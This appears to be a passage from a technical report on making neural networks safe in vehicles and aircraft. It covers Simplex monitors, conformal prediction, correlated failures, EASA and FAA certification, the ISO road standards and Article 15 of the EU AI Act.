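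Suppose a network drives a car towards a stationary obstacle, and the fallback is to brake hard. The car needs a distance of at least

v × T + v² ÷ 2a

where *v* is its speed, *a* is its deceleration and *T* is the time from the switch's last check until the brakes take hold. At 20 metres per second, with a deceleration of 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.3 seconds, that is 39.3 metres. But the network still controls the car during the delay. If it could accelerate at 3 m/s², the car would need 42.5 metres, and the switch has to use this larger figure.

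The envelope therefore has to meet two conditions. The fallback must be able to keep the machine safe starting from any state inside the envelope, with the machine's actual brakes, tyres and load. The machine must also be unable to leave the envelope in the time it takes to check, decide and hand over to the fallback, whatever the network does meanwhile.

That time has to be the longest possible, not the average. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built a Simplex system for a wheeled robot. Their switching software took 0.028 milliseconds on average but 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case, almost 150 times as long. Even that was less than a tenth of the interval between the robot's commands.

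An envelope that is too large is dangerous, and one that is too small makes the switch intervene when the network is doing well. Jäger and colleagues reduce these needless interventions by calculating safe regions for many conditions in advance. The robot then assembles the region that fits its current situation and chooses among several fallbacks.

Engineers also need a rule for returning control to the network, because rapid alternation between two controllers can make a machine unstable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes filters that avoid switching by gradually changing the network's command to keep it within the safety limits. Jäger and colleagues object that such filters can turn on and off rapidly near those limits, which wears out the machinery, and that the filters' calculations may not finish in time.

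A fallback doesn't help if a fault in the network's software can also disable it. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, ran the network and the fallback on one chip but in separate domains. The network ran under Linux, while the sensors, motors, switch and fallback belonged to a protected domain. The switch can also treat a late answer from the network as a failure. The arrangement worked on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, but engineers must also verify the software that separates the domains.

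### Three monitors and how they err

The simplest monitors check physical limits, such as a maximum speed or a minimum distance from people. They can't catch a wrong answer that is physically plausible, for example when a network classifies a road as empty while a pedestrian is standing there.

Tight limits cause the opposite problem. They can restrict a network so much that it merely imitates the limiter, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in 10,000 simulated scenarios in which a learned controller moved a robot arm near a worker. Each safeguard increased the share of scenarios that ended safely, and using all of them increased it more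 than any one alone. But in some scenarios the safeguards intervened when the controller would have finished safely without them.

ODD monitors check whether the system is still in its operational design domain. To build one, developers collect examples of all the ways the system could leave the domain and choose how sensitive the monitor should be. Because departures are rare, even a good monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one minute in 1,000 is foggy, and a monitor detects 99% of foggy minutes but also raises an alarm in 1% of clear ones. In 100,000 minutes, it gives 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Operators who see ten false alarms for every correct one will want a less sensitive monitor, which will miss more fog.

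Out-of-distribution detectors flag unfamiliar inputs by comparing each input with the training data. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) calls checking that inputs fit the expected distribution an "essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance on new data. The National Academies want every learned component to have its own detector, but they note that testing one is paradoxical, because developers who collect an unfamiliar input will usually want to train the network on it, which makes it familiar.

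In SMIRK, the simulated emergency braking system, the anomaly detector cut false alarms by a factor of 14 but made the system miss pedestrians at close range almost 18 times as often. Nearly all the additional misses overall were of the road worker, who did not appear in the detector's training data.

In a sense the detector was right, because the road worker was unfamiliar. The harm came from the response, since SMIRK does not brake for a detection it rejects as unfamiliar. The National Academies suggest that a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down as it approaches, which may let it recognise the object, and that at night it could turn up its headlights. A requirement for a monitor therefore has to cover what the system does after an alarm as well as how often the monitor is wrong.

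### Calibrated uncertainty and conformal prediction

A network can also output a confidence level with each prediction. The confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the network is right. For example, if the network predicts with 99% confidence that a pedestrian is heading to one of a set of places, the true destination should be in that set 99% of the time.

The National Academies say that calibration takes comparatively little data, but that the data have to resemble what the system will meet in use. Otherwise a network may be very confident and wrong. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) argue in *GURU* that a network's own confidence can't serve as an independent check, because it has the same blind spots as the network. They work for a company that sells an alternative, but the argument doesn't depend on their product.

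Conformal prediction turns any network's estimates into ranges with a mathematical guarantee. Take a network that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead:

1. The developers collect 999 cases that they did not use in training and record how far off the network was in each.
2. They sort these errors from smallest to largest. For a 95% guarantee, they take the error in position (999 + 1) × 0.95 = 950. Suppose it is 3 metres.
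3. In use, the system reports each estimate as a range of 3 metres either way.

The range will contain the true distance at least 95% of the time however bad the network is, though a bad network gets a wider range. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 999, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being in the first 950.

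The guarantee assumes that the new case is interchangeable with the old ones, a property statisticians call exchangeability. Distribution shift breaks this assumption, and so does collecting all 999 cases from one stretch of video, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases. Suppose 4% of cases are foggy, and the range is always wrong in fog but right in 99% of other cases. It is then right in 0.96 × 0.99 = 95.04% of all cases, so the system meets a 95% guarantee even though it fails every time there is fog. Developers can calibrate separately for fog, but only if they thought of fog and can detect it.

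Very high confidence levels require as much data as very low failure rates do. To guarantee no more than one miss in a million, developers need at least 999,999 calibration cases. With fewer, the position in step 2 falls beyond the end of the list, and the method can guarantee only an infinite range. Some methods update the calibration during use to follow changing conditions, but they usually need the true answers to do so, and the car will have acted on any wrong predictions before those answers arrive.

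### Why two channels are rarely a thousand times better than one

Engineers often duplicate a part so that the system fails only if both copies do. If each of two channels fails once in 1,000 demands, and they fail independently, both fail once in a million. If a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from a cause that affects both, the probability becomes

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With *p* = 0.001 and β = 10%, the probability that both channels fail is 0.0001 + 0.0000008, or about one in 10,000. Shared failures account for over 99% of the total. A third channel with the same shared cause would hardly help, because it would fail along with the other two. Even if only 1% of failures are shared, the probability is about one in 91,000, which is 11 times as high as with independent channels.

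Engineers call these common-cause failures. The same reasoning applies to a network and its monitor:

probability of an undetected error = probability that the network errs × probability that the monitor misses that error

The system's safety depends on how often the monitor misses the inputs that the network gets wrong. If the monitor misses 1% of bad inputs overall but half of those, undetected failures are 50 times as common as its average miss rate would imply. Testers have to run both components on the same inputs to measure this, because separate tests can't show how often they fail together. By the zero-failure rule, they need about 30,000 joint tests without a shared failure to support a claimed rate of one in 10,000, and 3 million to support one in a million.

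In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known experiment on shared failures in ordinary software. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million inputs. The versions failed on about 0.07% of inputs on average, and six never failed.

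However, two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as they would have if their failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed together. Some inputs were hard for many programmers. Redundancy still helped. In a follow-up, a majority vote among three versions cut the average failure rate about 19-fold, though the reduction would have been several hundredfold if failures had been independent.

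Neural networks probably have more in common than those programs did. Developers often train them on the same public data with similar methods, and two copies of one network will give the same wrong answer to the same picture. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared over 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even across different companies and designs. It may therefore be hard to find models that are accurate and also make independent errors.

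TR 5469 lists ways to make channels more diverse, including separate teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors. A different kind of sensor probably helps most, since an unusual coat that causes errors with a camera may not affect a radar. But the two sensors can share a power supply, a mounting bracket or the software that combines their results. Engineers have to look for these links and test the channels together, because different designs alone don't show that failures are independent.

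### How TR 5469 classifies AI

TR 5469, a 2024 report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, gives an example scheme for deciding which AI technologies engineers may use in which parts of a safety system. The scheme is based on how well engineers can assure the technology and what they use it for.

In Class I, engineers can develop and review the AI using existing safety standards. In Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that close the gap. In Class III, no known methods close it. A single product can span several classes. The software library that runs a neural network may be in Class I, but the trained network is more likely to be in Class II or III.

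The usage levels describe the AI's role:

| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety system and can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Works in the safety system but can't make decisions, as in some diagnostics |
| B1 | Helps only in development, but the resulting function can make decisions automatically |
| B2 | Helps only in development, and the resulting function can't make decisions |
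| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Is outside the safety function and can't affect it, because engineers have isolated it |

According to the report, no suitable methods are known for Class III technology at usage levels A1 to C. At level D, engineers can apply the existing standards to the safety function whatever the AI's class. Engineers who cannot move a network into a better class can still change its usage level by building a separate safety function around it, as in Simplex.

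A network in a Simplex system may not reach level D. The report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and a poor network does this by triggering the fallback more often. Suppose the fallback fails on one demand in 1,000. It would fail about once in 1,000 years if the network triggered it once a year, but about once in six weeks if the network triggered it every hour. To ignore the network's quality, engineers would have to show that the fallback is reliable enough even at the highest rate of demands the network could produce.

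TR 5469 is a guide without binding requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will have three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Part 1 contains requirements for AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI tools that help engineers develop safety functions. ISO/IEC intends it for use alongside the existing safety standards. According to BSI, Britain's standards body, the series also covers how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system.

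### When there is no simple checker

Simplex works well for controllers because engineers can describe a safe envelope in physical quantities such as speed and distance. It is harder to apply when perception is the safety function. The switch that protects a car from a bad steering command needs the positions of obstacles, and if only a neural network can supply them, the protection depends on that network.

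For some obstacles there is a simpler check. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, use a conventional program that looks for objects in the measurements of a lidar, a laser scanner. Geometry guarantees that the program detects any object whose height is at least

k × distance + b

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program. From this, engineers can calculate a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the network misses such an object, the program overrides it and brakes.

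The guarantee covers only detecting that an object exists, not identifying it. It assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away from the car. It therefore would not have covered Elaine Herzberg, who was walking across the road in Tempe. Bansal and colleagues describe crossing traffic as an open problem.

An earlier version of the system also braked for objects beside the road. To reduce such braking, Bansal and colleagues let the safety program use the network's lane markings, so that it brakes hard only for objects in the car's own lane. They prove that this preserves the guarantee as long as lane detection is correct. But in their test system, one network detects both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. The two detections meet their definition of independence because neither is an input to the other, but a dirty camera could still cause errors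 in both. According to their analysis, the risk can then be higher than if the safety program had ignored the lanes.

Other perception tasks have no geometric check. A laser scan can't show whether a traffic light is red or whether a child at the kerb is about to run. A second network could check the first network's output, but engineers would then have to show how often the two fail together.

A monitor also needs something safe to switch to. A car in a quiet street can usually stop, but stopping on a motorway can cause a crash. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its fallback has to keep it flying and land it. If landing depends on a camera and a neural network, the fallback needs the same perception that has just failed.

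Many designs rely on a person as the fallback. TR 5469 warns that this can add risk, for example when a driver who hasn't noticed black ice takes over because the automated car seems too cautious. In the Tempe crash, the operator was looking at her phone. A person also needs time to understand the situation before taking over, and in the braking example the whole delay was 0.3 seconds.

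## Certification in aviation and road vehicles

A regulator must approve the safety of an aircraft's design, including any learned components, before the aircraft can carry passengers. European authorities also approve each type of car before it goes on sale, while manufacturers in the US certify their own vehicles. In both industries, standards and guidance describe in detail what evidence developers should collect about a neural network, but specify much less about what results would make the network unacceptable.

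### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Aviation engineers build confidence in ordinary software through development assurance, the tracing, reviewing and testing that DO-178C describes. EASA extends this approach to neural networks as "learning assurance". Developers plan activities to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise and be robust.

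EASA explains the idea in a concept paper, whose second issue dates from March 2024. The paper is not binding, but applicants can use it to see what the agency expects, and the agency can apply it to individual projects. It covers AI that assists people (EASA's Level 1) and AI that works alongside people who can override it (Level 2).

The process is shaped like a W, or two Vs side by side. In the first V, developers work from requirements to a trained network, then test it. In the second, they convert the network into the program that will run on the aircraft, then test that program. Conventional engineering continues alongside this process for the rest of the system.

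Suppose a company wants approval for a network that finds the runway in camera images and shows pilots where to land. Its engineers first write requirements for the network's safety, security and function. They also turn the aircraft's operating conditions into an operational design domain (ODD) for the network, with a range for each parameter. Some parameters, such as camera contrast or blur from vibration, matter only to the network. One range can depend on another, so the engineers might allow less rain at night than by day. Further requirements cover where the data come from, how people label them and how to protect them from corruption.

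Next, the engineers collect and label images and divide them into three sets. They train the network on the training set, compare versions on the validation set, and keep the test set for the final evaluation. In safety-related applications, the test set should share no images with the other two. EASA may tolerate some overlap in less critical applications.

EASA suggests checking whether the images cover the ODD by dividing the ODD into boxes, one for each combination of parameter ranges, and counting the images in each. Ten parameters with five ranges each give 5¹⁰ boxes, or about 9.8 million, and most would be empty in any data set the company could afford. For the final checks, EASA instead asks for performance results across pairs of parameters. Ten parameters make 45 pairs with 25 combinations each, so the engineers would need results for 1,125 combinations. Like SMIRK's scenarios,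 these checks can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are present at once.

Before training, the engineers write down the network's design, the learning algorithm, the metrics and the acceptable level for each metric. EASA leaves those levels to the applicant because they depend on how the network will be used. The engineers also have to show that the training is stable. If they replace some of the images or start from different random weights, they should get a network that performs about as well.

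Applicants then run the trained network on the test set. If the result is poor, they can collect more images or change the settings and train again, but they may need a new test set because they used the old one to guide their choices. EASA also asks for generalisation bounds. As long as the bounds for large networks remain too loose, applicants can use bounds that rely on a large test set.

EASA separates two kinds of robustness. The network has to be stable under ordinary disturbances, such as sensor noise, throughout the operational design domain (ODD). It also has to cope with adverse conditions, which engineers test with adversarial examples, inputs from outside the ODD, and difficult cases such as snow and fog. EASA considers formal proofs a promising method for this but notes that they seem limited to small regions around particular inputs.

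After converting the network, the engineers repeat the tests of performance, stability and robustness. They also test the program on the aircraft's computer with its sensors connected. Finally, they check whether the tests cover every requirement, whether the test images cover the ODD, and whether they can explain every discrepancy in the results.

### Limits on criticality

EASA may refuse the runway network because of its role, however well it does in these tests. At first, the agency will accept networks trained on labelled data only if no part of the learned component is at level A or B, the levels for failures with catastrophic or hazardous effects. It will accept networks trained on unlabelled data only at level D, where the worst effect is minor. EASA's reasons are that there is little experience with its guidance in service and that methods for meeting several difficult objectives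 at the highest levels don't exist yet.

The company can't give the network a lower assurance level on the grounds that it is only one part of a larger system. The network may qualify for level C or D if pilots can see the runway and use its advice only as a supplement, but it won't if the aircraft lands in cloud using the network alone. EASA also won't accept a network that continues learning in service.

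An international committee of EUROCAE and SAE International has set nearly the same limit in ED-324, a draft standard for machine learning in aviation, numbered ARP6983 in the US. According to their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first version covers only networks trained on labelled data and then frozen, up to level C. Developers can't use the standard if the hazard analysis gives a higher level. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on initial guidance for levels A and B.

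EASA and ED-324 set different limits for air traffic control software, which is graded on its own scale, with level 1 the most critical. EASA's 2024 paper excluded learned components at levels 1 and 2, but the August 2025 draft of ED-324 covered level 2. A supplier could therefore follow the draft and still have a level 2 component that EASA would not accept at first.

### The FAA's measured properties

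The FAA works from individual projects instead of starting with general guidance. When an applicant proposes something new, it and the agency can agree on how to assess it and record the agreement in an "issue paper". The agency accepts on its *Technical Discipline* web page on machine learning that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

But the FAA is also concerned that the ED-324 draft emphasises how developers build a network more than how well the finished network works. In meetings with industry, it described the properties that it wants applicants to turn into requirements and then measure. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six, and the last column of the table shows what each might mean for a network that recommends a cruising altitude.

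| Property | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data | Difference from the known best altitude |
| Behaviour | What the network does inside and outside its ODD | Its advice for an aircraft heavier than any in the ODD |
| Expected error | The statistical error when the network makes predictions | Typical error on future flights |
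| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | How certain the engineers are that the error stays below 500 feet |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes | Change in advice after a small change in wind speed |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Data for every permitted weight and temperature |

The FAA sets no required threshold for any of these properties. Applicants write the requirements for their own system and then show that the deployed network meets them. Most of the properties have a close counterpart in EASA's objectives. For example, sensitivity corresponds to stability, and expected error to generalisation. The FAA and EASA disagree mainly about how much the development records should count as evidence in their own right.

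The FAA and EASA can mean different things by "learning assurance". In *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems*, Pham (2025) assigns it to the people who write the training software, while making the network's developers responsible for how it behaves and the applicant responsible for the safety of the aircraft. Pham is the FAA's chief adviser on AI, but the slides present an engineering view, not official policy. Learning assurance in Pham's sense could be complete before anyone has tested the network, whereas EASA's version includes those tests.

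### Recommended Cruise Level

Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, tried the FAA's approach with Recommended Cruise Level, a function that suggests the best altitude to pilots. A conventional algorithm can do this but needs a lot of computing, so Collins used a compact neural network. Because the function only advises pilots, it is at level D. Collins and the FAA could therefore work out what new evidence a network requires without exposing flights to much risk.

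Collins gave the FAA a white paper describing the network's design, intended use and operational design domain. It also explained how Collins had collected and selected the training data and which tools and settings it had used, and it reported tests of the network's accuracy and reliability. The FAA made no allowance for the network being only a small part of the software. The two sides agreed on a method for showing compliance, and the FAA approved an issue paper that applies this method under several of the agency's equipment standards.

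Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude that existing processes can be used to certify new machine-learning algorithms. The case supports this for a simple advisory function, but two things probably made it easier than most:

- At level D, DO-178C doesn't require any particular amount of structural coverage, so Collins didn't have to find a substitute for it.
- The conventional algorithm could presumably supply the correct answer for any test input. EASA allows networks that imitate an accurate model to be tested entirely on data from that model. No algorithm can do the same for a pedestrian detector.

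In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, a speaker named Ford argues against reinventing assurance for neural networks. Ford thinks engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, regardless of how they implement it. This works well when engineers can calculate the right behaviour, as they can for a cruising altitude.

### Where the aviation rules stand

In early December 2026, most of the new documents were still proposals or drafts:

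| Document | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NPA 2025-07, EASA's first proposed AI rules | General requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, for Levels 1 and 2 | Comments closed in March 2026 |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 3 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Industry standard for machine learning up to level C | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 |
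| ED-324 use cases and supporting information | Material to help developers apply the standard | Drafts, planned for 30 June 2027 |

The proposed rules are dated 10 November 2025, and the draft of Issue 3 is dated 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026). EASA proposed the rules in response to the EU's AI Act and expects them to maintain the current level of safety. According to *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* (Avionics and Testing Innovations), the rules cover networks trained on labelled or unlabelled data, and EASA plans to add generative AI and other techniques later. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency still had to respond to comments. EASA also plans a second proposal that will apply the general rules to individual parts of aviation.

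Issue 3 of the concept paper goes further than the proposed rules by exploring Level 3 applications, in which the person in charge may be somewhere else or not present at all (EASA, 2026).

ED-324 is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and planned to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives the end of December, and the committee has another meeting on 7 December. EASA wanted the standard in time to support its rules. The first version also leaves out information security and human factors, and EUROCAE is preparing separate reports on both.

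The US and the EU normally accept much of each other's certification work, partly because they use the same standards. Without a common standard for machine learning, a company may have to prove the same network safe twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that this could make some products too expensive to certify, including ones that would make flying safer. They recommend joint FAA and EASA pilot projects, which could also show whether the agencies would reach the same decision about a given network.

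### ISO 26262 and harm from faults

Carmakers use three standards, each covering a different cause of harm. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. Engineers list the ways a fault could create danger and assess how badly each could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm.

The answers determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. Sudden full braking on a motorway could score highest on all three questions, making it ASIL D. If most drivers could avoid the harm, it would drop to ASIL C. Engineers then write a safety goal, such as preventing unwanted braking, and assign its level to the parts that must achieve it.

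ISO 26262 sets numerical limits for hardware. At ASIL D, the target is less than one random hardware fault that defeats a safety goal per 100 million hours. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) explains that the standard prescribes methods for software instead of a failure rate, and that these methods don't address errors caused by inadequate training data.

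Scholz and colleagues at the chip maker Infineon and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS use an electric motor to show how the standards fit together. The motor's controller needs the rotor's position. Normally a sensor measures it, but at higher speeds their system uses a neural network to estimate it from the motor's currents and voltages. This saves money and space, but a wrong estimate could make the controller apply the wrong force.

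If a memory fault changes one of the network's weights, ISO 26262 applies. The second standard applies if every part works but the network still gives poor estimates when the motor is very hot.

### ISO 21448 and scenarios nobody has thought of

ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It deals with harm that occurs when a function is not good enough for the situation or when people misuse it in a foreseeable way. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as heat in the motor or fog in front of a camera, that turn a weakness into a hazard. They set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk instead of assigning an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL).

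The standard divides all possible scenarios into four areas, shown here with examples from pedestrian detection:

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1: someone crosses in daylight, and the car brakes | Area 4: someone crosses on stilts, which nobody tested, and the car would brake |
| Hazardous | Area 2: the car often misses people in fog | Area 3: the car misses people in a type of coat that nobody tested |

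Developers try to shrink both hazardous areas. They can deal with known hazards by improving the network, adding a radar or excluding fog from the ODD. They first have to find unknown hazards, through analysis, simulation and driving on real roads. A scenario moves from area 3 to area 2 when they find it, and to area 1 once they have dealt with it.

Nobody can list what remains in area 3, but engineers can estimate how quickly new hazards are turning up. They can use a method that statisticians call the Good–Turing estimate:

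rate of new kinds ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ distance driven

Suppose test drivers cover a million kilometres and find 20 kinds of hazardous scenario that each occur exactly once. New kinds are still turning up about once every 50,000 kilometres, so the developers have probably missed many more. If every kind had occurred dozens of times, few common ones would be left to find.

The estimate assumes that customers drive in the same conditions as the testers. It also counts only the hazards that someone notices.

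### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

Applying ISO 21448 can reveal that the motor network fails in heat, but the standard was not written specifically for learned components. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers causes of failure that arise from how developers made the network. In the chain Scholz and colleagues describe, a weakness in development, such as having no training data from hot motors, leaves the network without a property it needs, in this case robustness to heat. The network then makes errors, which can create a hazard.

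The document covers the whole life of a data set, testing of AI systems and measures to keep them safe in use. It names properties that developers should consider at each stage, including robustness, resilience and explainability. Developers then use their data, the network's design and the test results together to argue that the vehicle is safe.

Scholz and colleagues warn that, with three standards and little guidance on combining them, teams may do the same work twice or make inconsistent assumptions. They propose a single V-model with the clauses of all three standards attached to its steps. This would make the connection between data and hazards easier to follow, but the model doesn't specify an acceptable error rate for a network.

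### A planned numerical limit

A project that started in 2026 aims to set numerical limits for automated driving in an international standard. According to 王, it is the first international standard on automotive AI safety that China has led. Chinese and American experts head the project jointly, with participants from Germany, France and Japan. Li Bo, a researcher at China's institute for automotive standards, says that existing standards contain only general principles, which this one should turn into measurable limits.

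The main limit is one failure per 10,000 operating hours, a rate that a small fleet could test in a month. Developers would divide this limit among the car's AI subsystems in different scenarios. If ten subsystems shared it equally, each could fail once in 100,000 hours. Showing that each subsystem meets its own limit would take 300,000 hours without a failure, although a fleet can collect those hours for all ten at once.

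How safe a car would be at Li's limit of one failure per 10,000 hours depends on what counts as a failure, which Li doesn't define. At an average of 25 mph, a car covers 250,000 miles in that time. Human drivers in Waymo's comparison had an injury crash about every 265,000 miles. A car at the limit would be about as dangerous as those drivers if every failure injured someone, and about 100 times safer if only one failure in 100 did. The limit is also 10,000 times looser than the ASIL D target for hardware, but that target applies only to faults that violate a safety goal.

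### What would make a network fail

The two industries differ most in whether they restrict the roles a network can fill. EASA would at first reject any network at level A or B, however well it performed. None of the three road standards has an equivalent ban, and Waymo's driverless taxis already use learned components to perceive other road users, a task in which a mistake could kill someone. Aviation's restriction keeps poorly understood networks out of dangerous roles, but it also prevents engineers from gaining experience with them in those roles.

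A network can also fail assessment in both industries because evidence is missing. If the test images overlap with the training images, the developers haven't met one of EASA's objectives, and an assessor who found the same overlap in a car project could reject the safety argument. On this point, the standards are specific enough for two assessors to reach the same conclusion.

A network is less certain to fail for poor performance, because the applicant usually sets the pass mark. An aircraft applicant can't set it freely, since the severity of a failure limits how often the whole function may fail, and the regulator can challenge the applicant's reasoning. But as Pai noted, current aviation guidance gives no method for converting that limit into a score for the network. Carmakers have even more freedom under ISO 21448, because they choose their own acceptance criteria. In either industry,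 a network with complete records could pass by meeting a target that was too low.

### Judging the process or the finished network

The FAA's objection to the ED-324 draft is based on the fact that two networks with identical weights, running on identical computers, behave the same way even if one has perfect records and the other has none. A team can follow every step of a prescribed process and still produce a bad network. Process standards can also go out of date as methods change. EASA needed a new issue of its paper to cover reinforcement learning, and the ED-324 committee plans a second version for the same reason. A requirement on the finished network's error rate would need less rewriting.

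The committee sees its draft as more than paperwork. SAE International and EUROCAE describe their approach as performance-based, with thresholds for performance and acceptable error. EASA's process also includes tests of the finished network, and the results go into the aircraft's safety assessment.

Assessors also have reason to examine the process, because they often can't interpret a measurement without knowing how the developers built the system. A high test score means less if the developers used the test images to choose among many versions, or trained the network on some of them. Nobody can discover this from the weights, but good records would reveal it. Even the FAA's list depends on such records, since assessors can't judge whether the data are complete without knowing which data the developers used.

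The more serious difficulty is how much testing the strictest limits require. The table applies the zero-failure rule at 95% confidence to the limits in guidance for large aeroplanes.

| Level | Worst effect | Failures allowed per flight hour | Hours needed without a failure | Time with 100 simulators running non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 months |
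| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 34 years |
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

These limits apply to a whole function, so a network may be allotted only a share of them, or other parts of the system may catch some of its errors. The simulators also have to be accurate, but measurement alone could be enough at level D and perhaps at level C, which supports the FAA's emphasis for the first applications. It becomes impractical at level B, where EASA and the ED-324 committee have also set their cutoff, although EASA cites a lack of experience and methods as its reasons.

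Above that line, developers would have to rely much more on proofs, system architecture and evidence about the process. Regulators and industry have yet to agree on what process evidence would be enough for a neural network at those levels.

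## The EU AI Act's robustness requirement and its standards

Unlike aviation and road-vehicle standards, which each cover one kind of machine, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets a single requirement for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, Article 15, for every "high-risk" AI system. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as ranking job applicants or marking exams (listed in Annex III). Others are high-risk because they are part of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts (listed in Annex I). Annex I also includes aircraft and cars, but the requirement applies to them only through their own approval rules, such as those EASA is writing.

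Article 15 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for the products in Annex I. In July 2026 the EU postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, one reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready.

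### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* web page has five paragraphs. An assessor could check a system against some of their wording today, but other parts depend on a decision that nobody has made.

| Paragraph | What an assessor can check now | What someone has to decide first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General duty | Nothing | What level is "appropriate", and how much performance may vary and still be "consistent" |
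| 2. Measurement | Nothing about a product, because the duty falls on the Commission | Which benchmarks and methods to use |
| 3. Declaration | Whether the instructions give accuracy levels and metrics | Which metrics are "relevant" |
| 4. Robustness and feedback loops | Whether the provider took any measures | What "as resilient as possible" means |
| 5. Cybersecurity | Whether measures exist against the listed attacks | Which attackers the system has to resist |

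Under paragraph 1, a system must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform "consistently" throughout its life. Consistency is easier to test, because an assessor can measure it once someone sets a baseline and a permitted drop, such as two percentage points below the accuracy at launch. Judging whether a level is "appropriate" requires a reason for choosing that level over another.

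Paragraph 3 is the most definite, but a provider (the company that puts the system on the market) can meet it with a useless number. If one in 100 people screened has tuberculosis, software that reports every chest X-ray as healthy is 99% accurate. An assessor could object only that accuracy is not a "relevant" metric here. An honest declaration is still useful. If the instructions state that the software misses 5% of cases and a hospital finds that it misses 15%, the hospital has evidence against the provider. Paragraph 3 covers only accuracy, but Article 13 also requires the instructions to give the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested.

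Paragraph 4 concerns accidental problems. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Read literally, the wording sets no fixed level. Software that misses 3% of patients would fail if 2% was achievable, and software that misses 10% would pass if nobody could do better. The paragraph doesn't mention cost. The requirement can also conflict with paragraph 1, because making a network more robust can make it less accurate, as Bunzel's comparison of image classifiers showed. Providers "may" use backup and fail-safe plans but don't have to, so an assessor can't fail a product just for lacking them.

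The rule on feedback loops, also in paragraph 4, applies to systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Suppose an employer interviews only the applicants a program ranks highly, and the program learns from the results. If the program starts out undervaluing people with career breaks, the employer rarely interviews them and the program gets little data to correct the bias. The employer could measure this bias by also interviewing some applicants at random. The provider must reduce the risk of such loops "as far as possible", so an assessor can check that a safeguard exists but not whether the remaining bias is small enough. It is also unclear whether the rule covers a frozen model that its developers retrain every month on data shaped by its earlier rankings, even though this can create the same loop.

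Paragraph 5 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. It lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". The article doesn't define "model flaws", which are weaknesses rather than attacks. Providers need measures against the listed items only "where appropriate". Like ETSI's baseline standard, the paragraph doesn't specify what kind of attacker a system must resist, the attacker's budget or an acceptable attack success rate.

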